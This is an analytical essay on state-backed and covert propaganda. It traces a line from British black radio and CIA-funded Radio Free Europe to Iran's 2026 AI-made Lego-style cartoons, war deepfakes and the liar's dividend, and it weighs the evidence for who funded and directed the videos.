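Sefton Delmer, who later ran the daily newspaper for German soldiers, ran a series of British radio stations that posed as German. The first, Gustav Siegfried Eins, began on short wave in May 1941. Its speaker called himself *der Chef* ("the Chief") and sounded like a patriotic, old-school Prussian officer broadcasting secretly from inside Germany. He raged at the Nazi party's corrupt bosses, and in his first broadcast he cursed Churchill so foully that few listeners would have suspected the British. Peter Seckelmann, a German exile who had written detective stories, played the Chief and recorded the broadcasts in Bedfordshire.

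Britain secretly made, paid for and directed these programmes. To maintain the disguise, Delmer needed native speakers with the right accents, as well as current slang and gossip, some of which came from prisoners of war. When he retired the Chief in late 1943, he staged a Gestapo raid in which the character was shot on air. According to Delmer, an engineer who knew no German then broadcast the recording a second time.

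Soldatensender Calais ("Soldiers' Radio Calais"), which began that October, was less well disguised. It mixed dance music and accurate news with misleading items, and its transmitter was one of the most powerful in Europe. About five weeks later, Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary that the station evidently came from England and was doing a very clever job. Many German soldiers probably guessed the same and listened anyway. The German name at least gave them an excuse if an officer caught them. Delmer recounted the operation in his 1962 memoir, *Black Boomerang*.

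### Radio Free Europe's secret sponsor

Radio Free Europe, which began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in July 1950, was open about its American connections but hid the fact that most of its money came from the CIA. Its official owner was a committee of prominent private citizens, and a campaign called the Crusade for Freedom asked ordinary Americans for donations. The donations were real but covered only a small part of the cost. This arrangement let the US government support broadcasts that its diplomats could disown.

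The CIA funded the programmes, but émigré journalists in Munich wrote and read them. American officials set general policy and left the editors a good deal of freedom. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, one programme suggested that Western help might come if the rebels held out, which was not American policy. An internal review later found fault with several of the Hungarian broadcasts.

Communist governments had from the start accused the station of working for American intelligence, as they would have done whether or not it was true. Journalists exposed its cover in 1967, when the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA was funding an American student organisation and other reporters traced the money further. In January 1971 Senator Clifford Case described on the Senate floor how the station was funded, and Congress soon began paying for it openly. The station's surveys of East European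 travellers still showed large audiences. Listeners in Warsaw had probably assumed that Washington was paying, so the Americans who had sent in donations had more reason to feel deceived.

### "Totally independent"

Explosive Media at first admitted making the videos but, according to the BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, told interviewers that it was "totally independent". *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026), written for the Iranian exile news site IranWire, reports that a member told The New Yorker much the same.

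Tabriz also writes that the studio described itself as the continuation of a group called L.O.S.E.R., which made a video called "Narrative of Conquest" in the first week of the war. The title sounds like another translation of *Narrative of Victory*, the Lego-style clip that Iranian state media aired. If it is the same clip, state media were showing the work of the studio's founders almost from the start of the war. But the details are shaky, because Tabriz dates the group's announcement on X to 27 February, the day before the war began. "L.O.S.E.R." may also not be a group at all, since one of the studio's videos in March featured a rap calling Trump a loser.

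State media helped to distribute the cartoons. Tabriz cites the analysis firm Graphika, which found that Russia's RT and Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, were reposting the studio's Telegram videos on X within an hour. This could mean they had advance notice, or just that Tasnim's staff received alerts when the studio posted.

In April, the representative known as Mr Explosive admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", contradicting the claim of total independence. He had already told the broadcaster in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. He said it was "honourable to work for the homeland".

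The admission is the best evidence about payment because it damaged the studio's story, but he didn't say which projects the officials had bought, what they paid, or whether any was a Lego-style cartoon. A small company could sell a ministry one video and make the next for itself, though it would probably avoid annoying a good customer in either. By 18 April, RTÉ was reporting that the studio acknowledged the government as a customer but claimed editorial independence. RTÉ thought Iran's rulers would have shut the studio down if they did not support it, which is plausible, but they could support it without writing its scripts.

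### Who was still online

Alimardani's remark to McNeil about bandwidth implies that somebody in authority let the studio stay online during the shutdown. In her essay, which does not mention the studio, she explains how such permission works. The authorities give selected people "white SIM" cards, which bypass the national filtering system. Versions of this have existed since at least 2013, and the government formally adopted the system in July 2025. On 10 March 2026 its spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, said, "For those who can carry our voice further, opportunities will be provided." Alimardani calls this a transaction, in which people get internet access in exchange for spreading the government's message. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes the same system and reports that approved accounts posted steadily on X throughout the shutdown.

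The studio could have got online another way, such as through a smuggled satellite terminal. *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media*, one researcher's analysis of the studio's Telegram posts, includes an interview in which the founder says the team uses AI tools that it built itself or reaches through a VPN. But a VPN can only disguise an internet connection that the user already has.

Mr Explosive told the BBC that he was calling over "journalist internet" granted by the government. So the state gave the studio, or at least its spokesman, internet access that most Iranians could not get. Officials could presumably withdraw it, which would give them influence over the studio without written orders. It is unknown whether they attached any conditions.

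The studio openly supported Iran. When Iranians began to get back online in late May, it told them on Telegram that it had been "waging a media war in Iran's favour", The National (2026) reported.

### The presenter and the politician

Global Affairs Canada went further, calling the studio "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician and former nuclear negotiator who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Its case depends on one man who presents the studio's Farsi videos.

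| Step in the argument | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The presenter helps to make the studio's content | He appears in more than twenty Farsi videos, the earliest from June 2025 | Good for the Farsi videos, weaker for the cartoons, which have no presenters |
| He collaborated on a Lego-style video | An Instagram post of 17 March 2026 lists the account of a man who "strongly resembles" him, and Instagram requires a collaborator's consent | Good on consent, but the analysts matched the two men by appearance |
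| He worked for Jalili | He belonged to the social media team for Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign and kept appearing on Jalili's accounts | Strong, if he is the same man |
| Jalili's account promoted the studio | He appeared on it telling people to follow him at Explosive Media | Fairly strong, but the date is doubtful |
| Jalili or his associates agreed to this | The account belonged to Jalili | A reasonable guess, with no document or witness |

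The collaborator credit may mean that the man helped to make the video, or only that he helped to publicise it. An endnote attributes the post to a different Instagram account, and a shared post appears on the page of everyone who accepts the invitation to collaborate.

The conflicting dates for the promotion on Jalili's account are a bigger problem. The posts cited in the endnote are older than the studio accounts that the analysts studied, perhaps because the studio had an earlier channel under its Farsi name or because a link is wrong.

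The study's conclusion depends on the two men being the same person, the promotion really being for this studio, Jalili's office having approved it, and the relationship still existing in March 2026. It is therefore less certain than any one of those claims. If each had an 85 per cent chance of being true, to use an invented figure, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.85⁴, or about 52 per cent. "Likely" is a fair word for that, but the study's opening claim that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state is too strong.

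Even if the link to Jalili were certain, we would not know who directs the cartoons. Jalili lost the 2024 election to Pezeshkian and remains his political rival, so a studio close to Jalili would not necessarily take orders from the president's ministries. The "customer" could be another part of the state.

The analysis of the Telegram posts seems to be only weak evidence against long-standing state control. It covers 2,840 messages from 31 December 2025 to 9 April 2026 and finds that the channel went from "anti-regime" to "pro-regime" when the bombing began. But its examples of dissent are mild. They include advice to protest "within a framework", jokes about an economic adviser's appointment and a warning not to trust the American news site Axios. A supporter of Jalili could have posted all of these.

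Others blame the Revolutionary Guards (IRGC). The Jerusalem Post calls the studio "IRGC-linked", and Laura Loomer says the Guards produce the videos, but the newspaper gives no evidence for either claim. Tabriz writes that "soft war officers" reportedly made the cartoons. Ali Khamenei used that phrase for loyal students and activists in general, though it sounds like a military unit.

### Songs, donations and a soldier's pay

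On 30 November 2026 a member of the studio, again calling himself Mr Explosive, told the Chinese state channel CGTN that the group was independent and not run by the government. According to Gooya News, he said the group had income from music and claimed that a member of the US armed forces gives it part of his monthly salary. Nobody seems to have confirmed that this donor exists, and an American service member who did this would be taking a serious legal risk.

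A company can have a government customer without the government running it, so this does not flatly contradict what he told the BBC. But the income he listed, at least in Gooya's summary, does not include any from that customer. The cryptocurrency donations should be easier to check because Bitcoin payments are public. Anyone with the studio's address could add up what it has received, but could not easily learn who sent it. No such total seems to be available, and without one, or any financial accounts from the studio, we don't know how much of its money comes from fans and how much from officials.

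A Greek interviewer asked the team what it disliked about Iran's government. "We don't discuss our country's internal criticisms with foreign audiences," it replied, according to The Press Project. This reply doesn't show whether the team works for the state, because a state employee, a patriot, or anyone in Tehran who was afraid of prison would say the same thing.

### The nurse from Milwaukee

In July 2026, the makers briefly appeared to have been identified. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) attributed the Iranian Lego-style videos in its headline to a nurse from the United States. The Israeli site Mako ran a similar story, and both summarised a New York Post article about Mahdi Hemmat, a 37-year-old who describes himself as Iranian-American and worked at a Milwaukee hospital until 2025.

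Hemmat makes his own Lego-style videos and posts them on his own accounts, which have between 160,000 and 180,000 followers. He discussed his work openly in an April interview with RT. In torre.news' *Iran winning information war*, a repost of that interview, he calls Iran's strategy "brilliant", which sounds like an admirer describing someone else's campaign. None of these reports offers evidence that he works with Explosive Media or takes money from it. He may have contacts that nobody has found, but from what is known he is an independent sympathiser.

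Loomer blamed the studio for a video called "Bullseye Loomer", which she considered a further death threat from the Revolutionary Guards. Mako reports that Hemmat had posted a video of Loomer with a sniper's crosshairs over her head. If this was the same video, she attributed the work of a man in the United States to an Iranian military force. The mistake would have been easy to make, because Hemmat and the studio had both just published cartoons celebrating Lindsey Graham's death.

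Other imitators do not support Iran's government. Drew Ponder, an American who says his views are closest to those of Senator Bernie Sanders, makes Lego-style music videos about Trump's cabinet. He told The Daily Beast that each one takes him an hour or two with the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT, the music generator Suno and ordinary editing software. Campaigners in Greece against the US base at Souda Bay have adopted the style, as have opponents of the Islamic Republic. Tabriz describes a video in which a crowd drags away a toy Mojtaba Khamenei.

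So many people make these videos that viewers can tell almost nothing about a video's origin from its look. Someone could also easily fake a cartoon under Explosive Media's name, which would be black propaganda in Delmer's sense.

### A face in the Farsi videos

AI makes it easier for propagandists to hide their involvement. Delmer depended on exiles and prisoners who could imitate a German station, and Radio Free Europe had a building full of journalists in Munich. Any of them might reveal who was behind the broadcasts, and a listener might recognise a voice. A cartoon with generated voices needs no presenter, actors or camera crew.

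The Canadian analysts identified the man from the studio's older style of video, in which he had shown his face. They could not have recognised anyone from plastic figures with synthetic voices. If the studio had made only cartoons, the link to Jalili might never have been discovered.

But the accounts can still reveal who runs them. Late in 2025, X began showing users' locations, which exposed pro-government figures who were posting from Iran without a VPN. Alimardani says some people with white SIM cards had long passed for opposition voices. The studio also gave away much of its secret in interviews, which it needed to attract publicity and donations.

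### After the admission

It is hard to tell whether the studio lost any viewers because of the BBC's disclosure. The Canadian estimate of its audience covers only March, before the admission, and there is no comparable count for later months. The Graham video was popular in July, by the studio's own count, so the audience had not disappeared, but that is little evidence of whether it was growing or shrinking.

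Many viewers had probably never heard of the studio, or never believed it was independent. On 26 March WMUK (2026), an American public radio station, carried an NPR story that credited a Lego-style clip to Iranian state media. The GB News copy on TikTok also named Iranian state television as the source. According to Tabriz, the singer of The Strokes praised "the Iranian Lego videos" from the stage at the Coachella festival in California and said they had "more facts than local news". A fan who already thinks of the cartoons as Iran's has little reason to stop watching after learning that the government is a customer. Someone who had trusted the false dissident account in 2023 would have more reason to stop following it, because its influence depended on followers not knowing who ran it.

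## Openly fictional videos and faked footage

The fake dissident account of 2023 misrepresented both who was writing and what had happened. Explosive Media is vague about its backers, but nobody mistakes its Lego Trump for real footage of the president. In Business Day, Al-Marashi uses this difference to separate the cartoons from deepfakes, which are realistic recordings made or altered with AI and presented as genuine. The distinction is useful, but some of his own examples don't fit it.

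### Two F-35s and a flying car

Al-Marashi's downed F-35, an oversized jet that he says came from a flight simulator, seems to combine two fakes from June 2025. One was a still photograph of a wrecked jet, which PressOne.PH's *Suspected AI-generated jet photo misrepresented as downed Israeli F-35 stealth fighter* judged to be AI-made because of the jet's scale. The other was a clip from a simulator game. BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*, which draws on the BBC's fact-checkers, treats the two separately and reports more than 21 million TikTok views for the clip, which involved no AI.

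Iranian state television showed another AI-made wreck, with untouched grass around it and a misplaced Star of David. According to Factnameh, officials and state media repeated the claim about F-35s for weeks. State television retracted the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

Al-Marashi's figure of 100 million views for three deepfakes matches the one in the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, published on 20 June 2025, a week into the 12-Day War. The BBC gave it as the total for the "three most viewed fake videos" it had found. Just before that, the article mentions both AI-made videos and "fake clips" of damage in Israel, so it is slightly unclear whether all three were deepfakes.

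Another of the fabrications Al-Marashi lists, a strike on Tehran that left a crater in an intersection and sent cars flying, may be real. Factnameh describes an authentic video of an Israeli rocket throwing cars into the air on a busy Tehran street, which many people online dismissed as AI. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) discusses a disputed clip that may show the same attack. Analysts working with Alimardani and Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, found signs of AI in that clip, while the BBC's fact-checkers and the forensics expert Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. The clip was hard to test because it was a recording of a security-camera screen and had no metadata. The strike and the civilian casualties were confirmed. If Al-Marashi meant either of these videos, he was too quick to call it a fake.

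### The gates of Evin

On 23 June 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed Evin, a Tehran prison notorious for holding dissidents. Human Rights Watch puts the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 an account on X posted a clip of the prison's entrance blowing apart. Israel's foreign minister shared it with the words "Long live freedom, damn it!" in Spanish, and Sky News and the BBC also used it. The BBC's Persian service later called it fabricated. Alimardani and Gregory report that the clip contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article, which someone could have animated with AI.

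The bombing was real, which probably helped the fake clip pass as genuine. But the clip misrepresented the attack as a neat strike on a gate. Iranian authorities counted 80 dead, and human-rights groups reported that prisoners, visiting relatives and people living nearby were among the casualties.

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the clip to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts. The accounts dated from 2023 but had posted almost nothing before January 2025. At 12:36 they began urging people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners, and assured them that the area was safe, but the appeal failed. The researchers think an Israeli agency or a close contractor most likely ran the network, though they can't prove it. They consider an American agency the next possibility.

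Much of the researchers' case depends on timing. The clip appeared while bombs were still falling, a minute before the first genuine footage they could find, which suggests that somebody had prepared it in advance. But 48 minutes had passed since the first strike, and an old photograph can be animated for a few seconds in less time than that. The researchers concede that professionals could have worked that fast without a warning. The network's posting times match office hours in Israel, but also in several other countries in the region.

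In 1990, Kuwait's supporters spread an invented story about a real invasion without faking any pictures. That October a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. President Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International at first accepted it. In January 1992, after the war, the journalist John MacArthur revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. A public relations firm working for a group funded mainly by the Kuwaiti government had helped arrange her testimony. Later investigations found no reliable evidence for her account, though Iraqi troops did kill and torture people in Kuwait.

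### Counting the fakes of 2026

EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reports that 31 European fact-checking organisations published 1,502 articles in June 2025, 212 of them about the war, and that AI-generated content was the leading type of false news for the first time.

The 2026 war produced more fakes. Thompson (2026) identified over 110 different AI-generated images and videos from its first two weeks in the New York Times article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*. This count is a minimum because it excludes copies and anything the reporters missed. Copeland reports in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that the AI fakes the BBC examined had collected hundreds of millions of views.

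Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* uses a broader measure, the number of "Community Notes" on X that mention AI. Volunteers write these notes to add context to misleading posts. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes made up 7 to 8 per cent of the total over two months, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election. Brookings warns that a mention of AI doesn't prove that anyone used it. The search terms also included "bot" and "palm" (the name of a Google model), so the count could include complaints about spam accounts or a note about Palm Beach.

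One of the most popular fakes was again video game footage. IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos* cites a BBC finding that a clip of an Iranian missile attacking an American jet, viewed 70 million times, came from a game. AI fakes could worry even people with excellent sources. Ward, in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, describes videos of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. Trump said he had called his generals to ask whether they were real.

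### When fiction loses its label

Some of these fakes started out as open fiction. In June 2025 a Facebook user shared a video showing an American attack on an Iranian nuclear site. The video's original poster had clearly labelled it "AI-generated", according to AAP FactCheck's *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation*. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, took its "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video from a TikTok account that specialises in fantasies of destruction. In 2026 someone copied a clip from a gaming creator, who states in their profile that no real aircraft are involved, and passed it off as footage of a downed US warplane, as ARY News' *Clip shows video game simulation, not US warplane downed in Iran* found.

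Al-Marashi's distinction therefore depends more on how a video is presented than on what kind of video it is. A realistic clip made as open fiction can become faked footage when somebody crops out its watermark or writes a new caption. A Lego-style cartoon is much harder to pass off as real footage because everything in it looks like a plastic toy.

Other videos fall between the two because they show invented scenes of real events. After the bombing of the school in Minab, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted an AI-generated dramatisation of the children and the pilots, according to Alpert (2026), in *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*.

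### Does Baudrillard help?

Baudrillard sorted copies, or simulacra, into three orders. A first-order copy imitates an original, as a forged painting does. Second-order copies are mass-produced. A real Lego figure is one of millions from the same mould, and none of them is the original. In the third order, a model or a code generates the image without an original object to copy. The toy Trump fits the third order well, since nobody had to build a plastic figure and film it. Al-Marashi adds that the videos have nothing to do with the Danish company's intentions, but this would also be true of an unauthorised film made with real bricks.

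The Evin clip is a good example of hyperreality, a simulation that feels more real than the original, because it looked more like a precision strike than the actual bombing did. The cartoons are better described as satire than as hyperreality, because viewers get the joke only if they remember that the toy is not the president. Satire exaggerates what people already know about a target, and it works without anyone believing that the scene took place. *Der Fuehrer's Face* satirized Hitler in the same way in 1943.

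Another of Baudrillard's ideas, which Al-Marashi doesn't use, suits the cartoons better. In *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981), he argued that Disneyland is so plainly make-believe that visitors believe the America outside is real. An obviously fake cartoon might similarly make the next video in the feed look more trustworthy. This is only a guess for now, but researchers could test it by showing people a cartoon before a deepfake.

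Alpert, a former Biden administration official, argues instead that such memes operate "entirely outside the question of truth" and that their viewers care only whether a video confirms what they already feel. This may be true of many viewers, but at least one took a cartoon as a source of facts.

### The downed airman

On 3 April 2026 Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E with two airmen aboard. *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (Vergun, 2026) gives the official US account that rescuers recovered both men in just under 48 hours. The second rescue involved 155 aircraft, many of them sent to make the Iranians search in the wrong places.

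Explosive Media made a cartoon of the episode. NDTV's *AI-Made LEGO Animation Portraying US Airman Rescue Over Iranian Territory Goes Viral* describes it as a two-minute account of the rescue from Iran's perspective. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, the cartoon shows the Iranian military capturing the pilot. When the BBC objected that US forces had rescued him, Mr Explosive replied that there was "possibly" no lost pilot, although his own cartoon shows one, and that the Americans had come to steal uranium.

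An American TikTok influencer, @newswithsteph, told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far". She said they "broke the story" that the rescue was really a special operation for uranium.

They probably didn't. An X user was already promoting the uranium theory on 5 April, in a post reproduced in Global Village Space's *What we know about the race to rescue downed US airman*. Iran's foreign ministry raised it the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran alleges US rescue ops likely cover to 'steal enriched uranium'*. The ministry's spokesman argued that the pilot's supposed location was far from where the Americans had tried to land. The decoy flights might explain some of the activity elsewhere, though that explanation comes from the American side. The influencer may also have confused two studios, because HSToday's *Iran Mocks U.S. Pilot Rescue Operation In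 Lego‑Style Video* attributes a cartoon called "Uranium Heist in the Dead of Night" to PersiaBoi Studios.

She accepted a factual claim that she thought the cartoons had made, without mistaking plastic figures for real soldiers. Al-Marashi's distinction misses this because it concerns only whether the pictures look real. She is one person, though, and it is unclear how many of her viewers believed her.

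### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron described the liar's dividend in a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. Warnings about fakes can make this excuse more believable, because they teach the public how good deepfakes are.

The clearest case from 2026 concerns the school in Minab. Mahsa Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images of the victims as AI-generated or recycled. They had done no forensic work and offered remarks such as "The lighting is too good." Investigators later confirmed the images were authentic, but by then the claims had spread widely. Actual AI-generated fakes of the victims were also circulating, which made the problem worse.

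This differs a little from what Chesney and Citron described, because the people who dismissed the images had not bombed the school. Many presumably hated Iran's government and did not want it to gain sympathy, and they may have believed what they wrote. The United States benefited from their doubts without having to lie.

Netanyahu had the opposite problem when his office released a low-quality video on 13 March. Some viewers counted six fingers on one hand and took this as proof that the video was AI and that he was dead. He released more videos to show that he was alive, but the rumour persisted, and according to Brookings, X's chatbot, Grok, flagged videos of him as deepfakes. He had already used AI to make himself appear to speak Farsi, which probably made the rumour easier to believe.

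Past fakes can also hurt the side that made them. In March 2026 Iran released footage of what it said was a hit on an American F-35. The claim was plausible this time, because CNN's sources said an F-35 had made an emergency landing after what they believed was Iranian fire. FlightGlobal still thought the footage could be an Iranian fake based on details from CNN's report, or genuine video from a poor thermal camera. If it was genuine, the previous year's F-35 fakes had made it harder to believe.

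Al-Marashi's other term, "truth decay", is broader. RAND's researchers included the blurring of the line between opinion and fact as one of its trends. That describes the influencer's use of the cartoons better than a forged video.

### Labels and fact-checks

Viewers learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label on a Lego-style cartoon. The European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as content that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", which hardly describes toy figures. The Act also has lighter disclosure rules for obvious satire. X says it will suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI. Explosive Media could add that disclosure to every cartoon without weakening the humour.

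Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker, told the Reuters Institute that platforms need takedowns and labels for "truly fake" material. Visibly fake propaganda may break no rule, he says, but platforms shouldn't push it on everyone. If they restricted only state propaganda in this way, they would first have to decide whether videos from a studio with a government "customer" count.

Cartoons still face some fact-checking. The BBC challenged Mr Explosive about the airman and about his suggestion that Trump's circle associates with cannibals, for which it found no credible evidence. He defended the claims as true rather than saying the videos were only cartoons, which made the claims easier to check.

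Fact-checking a cartoon is still harder than exposing a forged photograph. A fact-checker could expose the F-35 image by pointing to the size of the bystanders, but a cartoon first has to be sorted into factual claims and jokes. A fact-checker can rate the pilot's capture false but can't do the same for Trump crying over a taco, because that scene expresses an opinion of him.

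## Messages that recur: ridicule, grievance and division

Iran's 2026 videos used new imagery to make mostly old arguments. Propagandists in earlier wars had also ridiculed enemy leaders, reminded minorities how their own country treated them, and told soldiers that their government was lying. These older cases help show what the studio and the embassies borrowed and what they changed.

### Inside the leader's head

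In March 2026, Iran's embassy in The Hague posted a parody of Pixar's *Inside Out*, a film in which small characters representing a girl's emotions work a control panel in her head. In the parody, demons work the panel in Trump's head. They demand that he lie to the press, and they slam a button marked "lie". The closing title is "Inside Out: Epstein's Client". According to Small Wars Journal, the embassy dedicated the video to the schoolchildren of Minab.

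404 Media compares the parody with a Second World War poster showing an X-ray of Hitler's head, full of skeletons and snakes. Little is known about the poster. A hobbyist's page, Film Inspector's *American Posters of World War II* (2013), lists it among American posters but gives no artist or publisher. The page is a weak source, since it describes X-rays as "very new" at the time, when they were more than forty years old.

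If the poster was American, its audience was already fighting Hitler, whereas the embassy used the same idea on Trump's own public. The snakes make Hitler look evil, while the demons make Trump look both evil and too weak to control his own mouth.

Wartime artists often mixed horror with ridicule. The Australian War Memorial's *The so-called higher race* describes a British poster of 1941 in which Hitler stands on his officers in a pond of blood and bows to a chimpanzee. The Fairfield Museum's *This is the Enemy* describes an American poster that shows him as a cross-eyed bowling pin, next to Mussolini and the Japanese prime minister, Hideki Tojo. Iranian propaganda treats Trump in the same mixed way. He drowns in a river of blood in one video and is a "loser" in another, and Iran's embassy in Russia made him a Minion, one of the yellow helpers from the *Despicable Me* films, struggling to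 open the Strait of Hormuz. A clip from Iran's embassy in Tajikistan, in which Jesus punches Trump, had more than 17 million views within a day, according to Alpert.

Ridicule can also carry a false claim. In the United States, a group called Fight for Freedom put up posters saying that Hitler's real name was Adolf Schicklgruber. Anyone who laughed at the name had probably also accepted the claim, which was false. Hitler's father was born with the surname Schicklgruber but changed it before Adolf was born, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

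### Leaflets for Black soldiers

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam and its allies in the South, the Viet Cong, wrote leaflets especially for Black American soldiers. The American diplomat Martin Herz collected examples from 1967 to 1969, and the Hoover Institution's *Preliminary Inventory of the Martin Florian Herz collection* (1999) quotes them. The writers relied heavily on Black Americans' own words, quoting the activist Stokely Carmichael as saying that the Vietnamese were not the enemy. They also praised the boxer Muhammad Ali for refusing to join the army. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, they told soldiers to follow King's teaching and stay out of Vietnam's affairs.

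The grievance was real, but the writers sometimes misstated the facts. In the leaflet "How 'Democracy' Operates", they claimed that Black people were 11 per cent of the US population, 30 per cent of the soldiers in Vietnam and 40 per cent of the dead. Only the first figure was right. The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* lists 7,243 Black Americans among 58,220 dead, or 12.4 per cent.

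The retired sergeant major Herbert Friedman, in *Race as a Military Propaganda Theme*, calls the leaflet's message a myth. That is fair for the war as a whole but not for its early years. Black soldiers made up 16 per cent of Americans killed in action from 1961 to 1966, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *African Americans in the Vietnam War*, an official American history sheet. This was about one and a half times their share of the population, whereas the leaflet's figure would have meant more than three and a half times. The Defense Department recognised the imbalance and tried to correct it. A soldier could roughly check the leaflet's 30 per cent claim by looking around his own unit.

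German propagandists had used the same grievance in both world wars. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Leaflet for Black American Soldiers* describes a leaflet promising that "colored people" in Germany could attend any church they liked. American segregation and lynching were real, but the propagandists left out what the Nazis thought of Black people. Other German leaflets tried to frighten white soldiers with pictures of Black men attacking white women.

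One of Explosive Media's cartoons shows George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, lying under a policeman's boot. In the lyrics, Iran is "standing here for everyone your system ever wronged", according to a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. Writing for 404 Media, Kelsey Atherton drew a comparison with Vietnam and placed the best of Iran's videos in a "grand tradition" of trying to persuade the other side to quit.

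The Vietnamese writers chose one group and gave it an instruction, such as "Go home now and alive!", whereas the Floyd lyric is for anyone with a complaint against America. In other clips, missiles carry dedications to Native Americans, Vietnamese villagers and the dead of Hiroshima. A leaflet writer could expect American soldiers to pick up a sheet beside an American base, but the studio could not know who would see a TikTok video. That may be why its videos appealed to the grievances of so many groups.

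The cartoons also omit people killed by Iran's own government. One missile is labelled "For Flight 655", after the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. The Middle East Institute, NUS, points out that the studio never mentions Flight 752, a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The cartoons also leave out the government's killing of thousands of protesters shortly before the war. Speaking to the BBC, Mr Explosive dismissed those protests as a "coup" that Trump had paid for. Floyd's murder and the downing of Flight 655 are real grievances, but these omissions undermine the claim to stand with everyone a government has wronged.

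### What Hanoi Hannah read

Hanoi Hannah, whose real name was Trịnh Thị Ngọ, tried to separate American soldiers from the politicians who had sent them. "They lie to you, GI," she says in a recording played in a radio report by Pham (2025). She called the Vietnam War Johnson's war, after President Lyndon Johnson, and told her listeners to get out while they were alive.

Ngọ, the daughter of a prosperous glass manufacturer, joined the state radio station, the Voice of Vietnam, in 1955. Ten years later it assigned her to address the arriving American troops under the name Thu Hương, "Autumn Fragrance". At the height of the war she had three half-hour segments a day. The defence ministry's propaganda department wrote her scripts, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *'Hanoi Hannah,' Whose Broadcasts Taunted And Entertained American GIs, Dies* (2016). She told the American military's newspaper,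 Stars and Stripes (1994), that she had agreed with the scripts and was never tempted to change a word.

That newspaper had been one of her main sources. She told the former war correspondent Don North (1991), in *Voices from the Past*, that her station had it flown in every day. The staff also used *Time*, *Newsweek* and the American news agencies. From these she read reports of anti-war protests and lists of dead Americans with their home towns, to make the soldiers "a little bit sad". She also played tapes by American opponents of the war, which she considered the most effective material because Americans would believe their own people before an adversary.

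Much of what she read was therefore true, but her war news often wasn't. The Los Angeles Times' *'Hanoi Hannah' Fondly Remembers Her Role* describes wild exaggerations, including claims that entire American divisions had been destroyed. Many North Vietnamese who knew English preferred the BBC or even the American military's station.

Veterans mostly remember laughing. Don North, who often listened with soldiers over a few beers, recalls that they threw empty cans at the radio and cheered when Ngọ named their unit. But WGBH's *Anyone who served in Vietnam probably remembers hearing this voice* (2016) notes that such details could also scare them. Some thought she had spies everywhere. One veteran told North that she had promised an attack for Ho Chi Minh's birthday just before he heard the first shots near Da Nang. Ngọ denied ever announcing an attack in advance. The veterans were recalling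 broadcasts from more than twenty years earlier, and North thinks the stories about her grew with each telling.

Hannah's best opportunity came when the American military's own station left out news. Mike Roberts, a Black marine from Detroit, remembered that Armed Forces Radio gave few details about the 1967 riot in his city, but Hannah knew which National Guard unit had gone in and with what weapons. She asked Black soldiers why they were fighting in Vietnam when they had their own battle at home. Roberts places this in June, but the riot was in July, so his memory isn't exact. He was angry at his own military but never thought of Hannah as a friend.

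### The Epstein files

The 2026 cartoons use the Epstein scandal in a similar way. They imply that if Trump is hiding something about a sex offender, Americans are dying and paying more for petrol to protect him. In one video he falls through a whirlwind of documents while a rapper warns that "the secrets are leaking". Another clip, aired by Iranian state media, suggests that he started the war to distract from the scandal, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026).

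Like Hannah's scriptwriters, the video-makers took their material from Americans. The files are real, and Trump and Epstein moved in the same social circles for years, but their friendship is not evidence of a motive for war, and the videos offer no other evidence. There is even less evidence for the cannibalism story. Viewers have no obvious way to check a rumour about why a president went to war, whereas Hannah's listeners could at least hope to find a dead soldier's name in *Stars and Stripes*.

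Americans were already making the distraction argument. The Jerusalem Post reported that a study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found the theory spreading quickly online alongside claims that Jews control US foreign policy. The studio seems to follow such debates closely. Small Wars Journal notes that Israel's influence over Washington became much more prominent in the studio's videos after Americans began arguing about it more.

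### Sounding American

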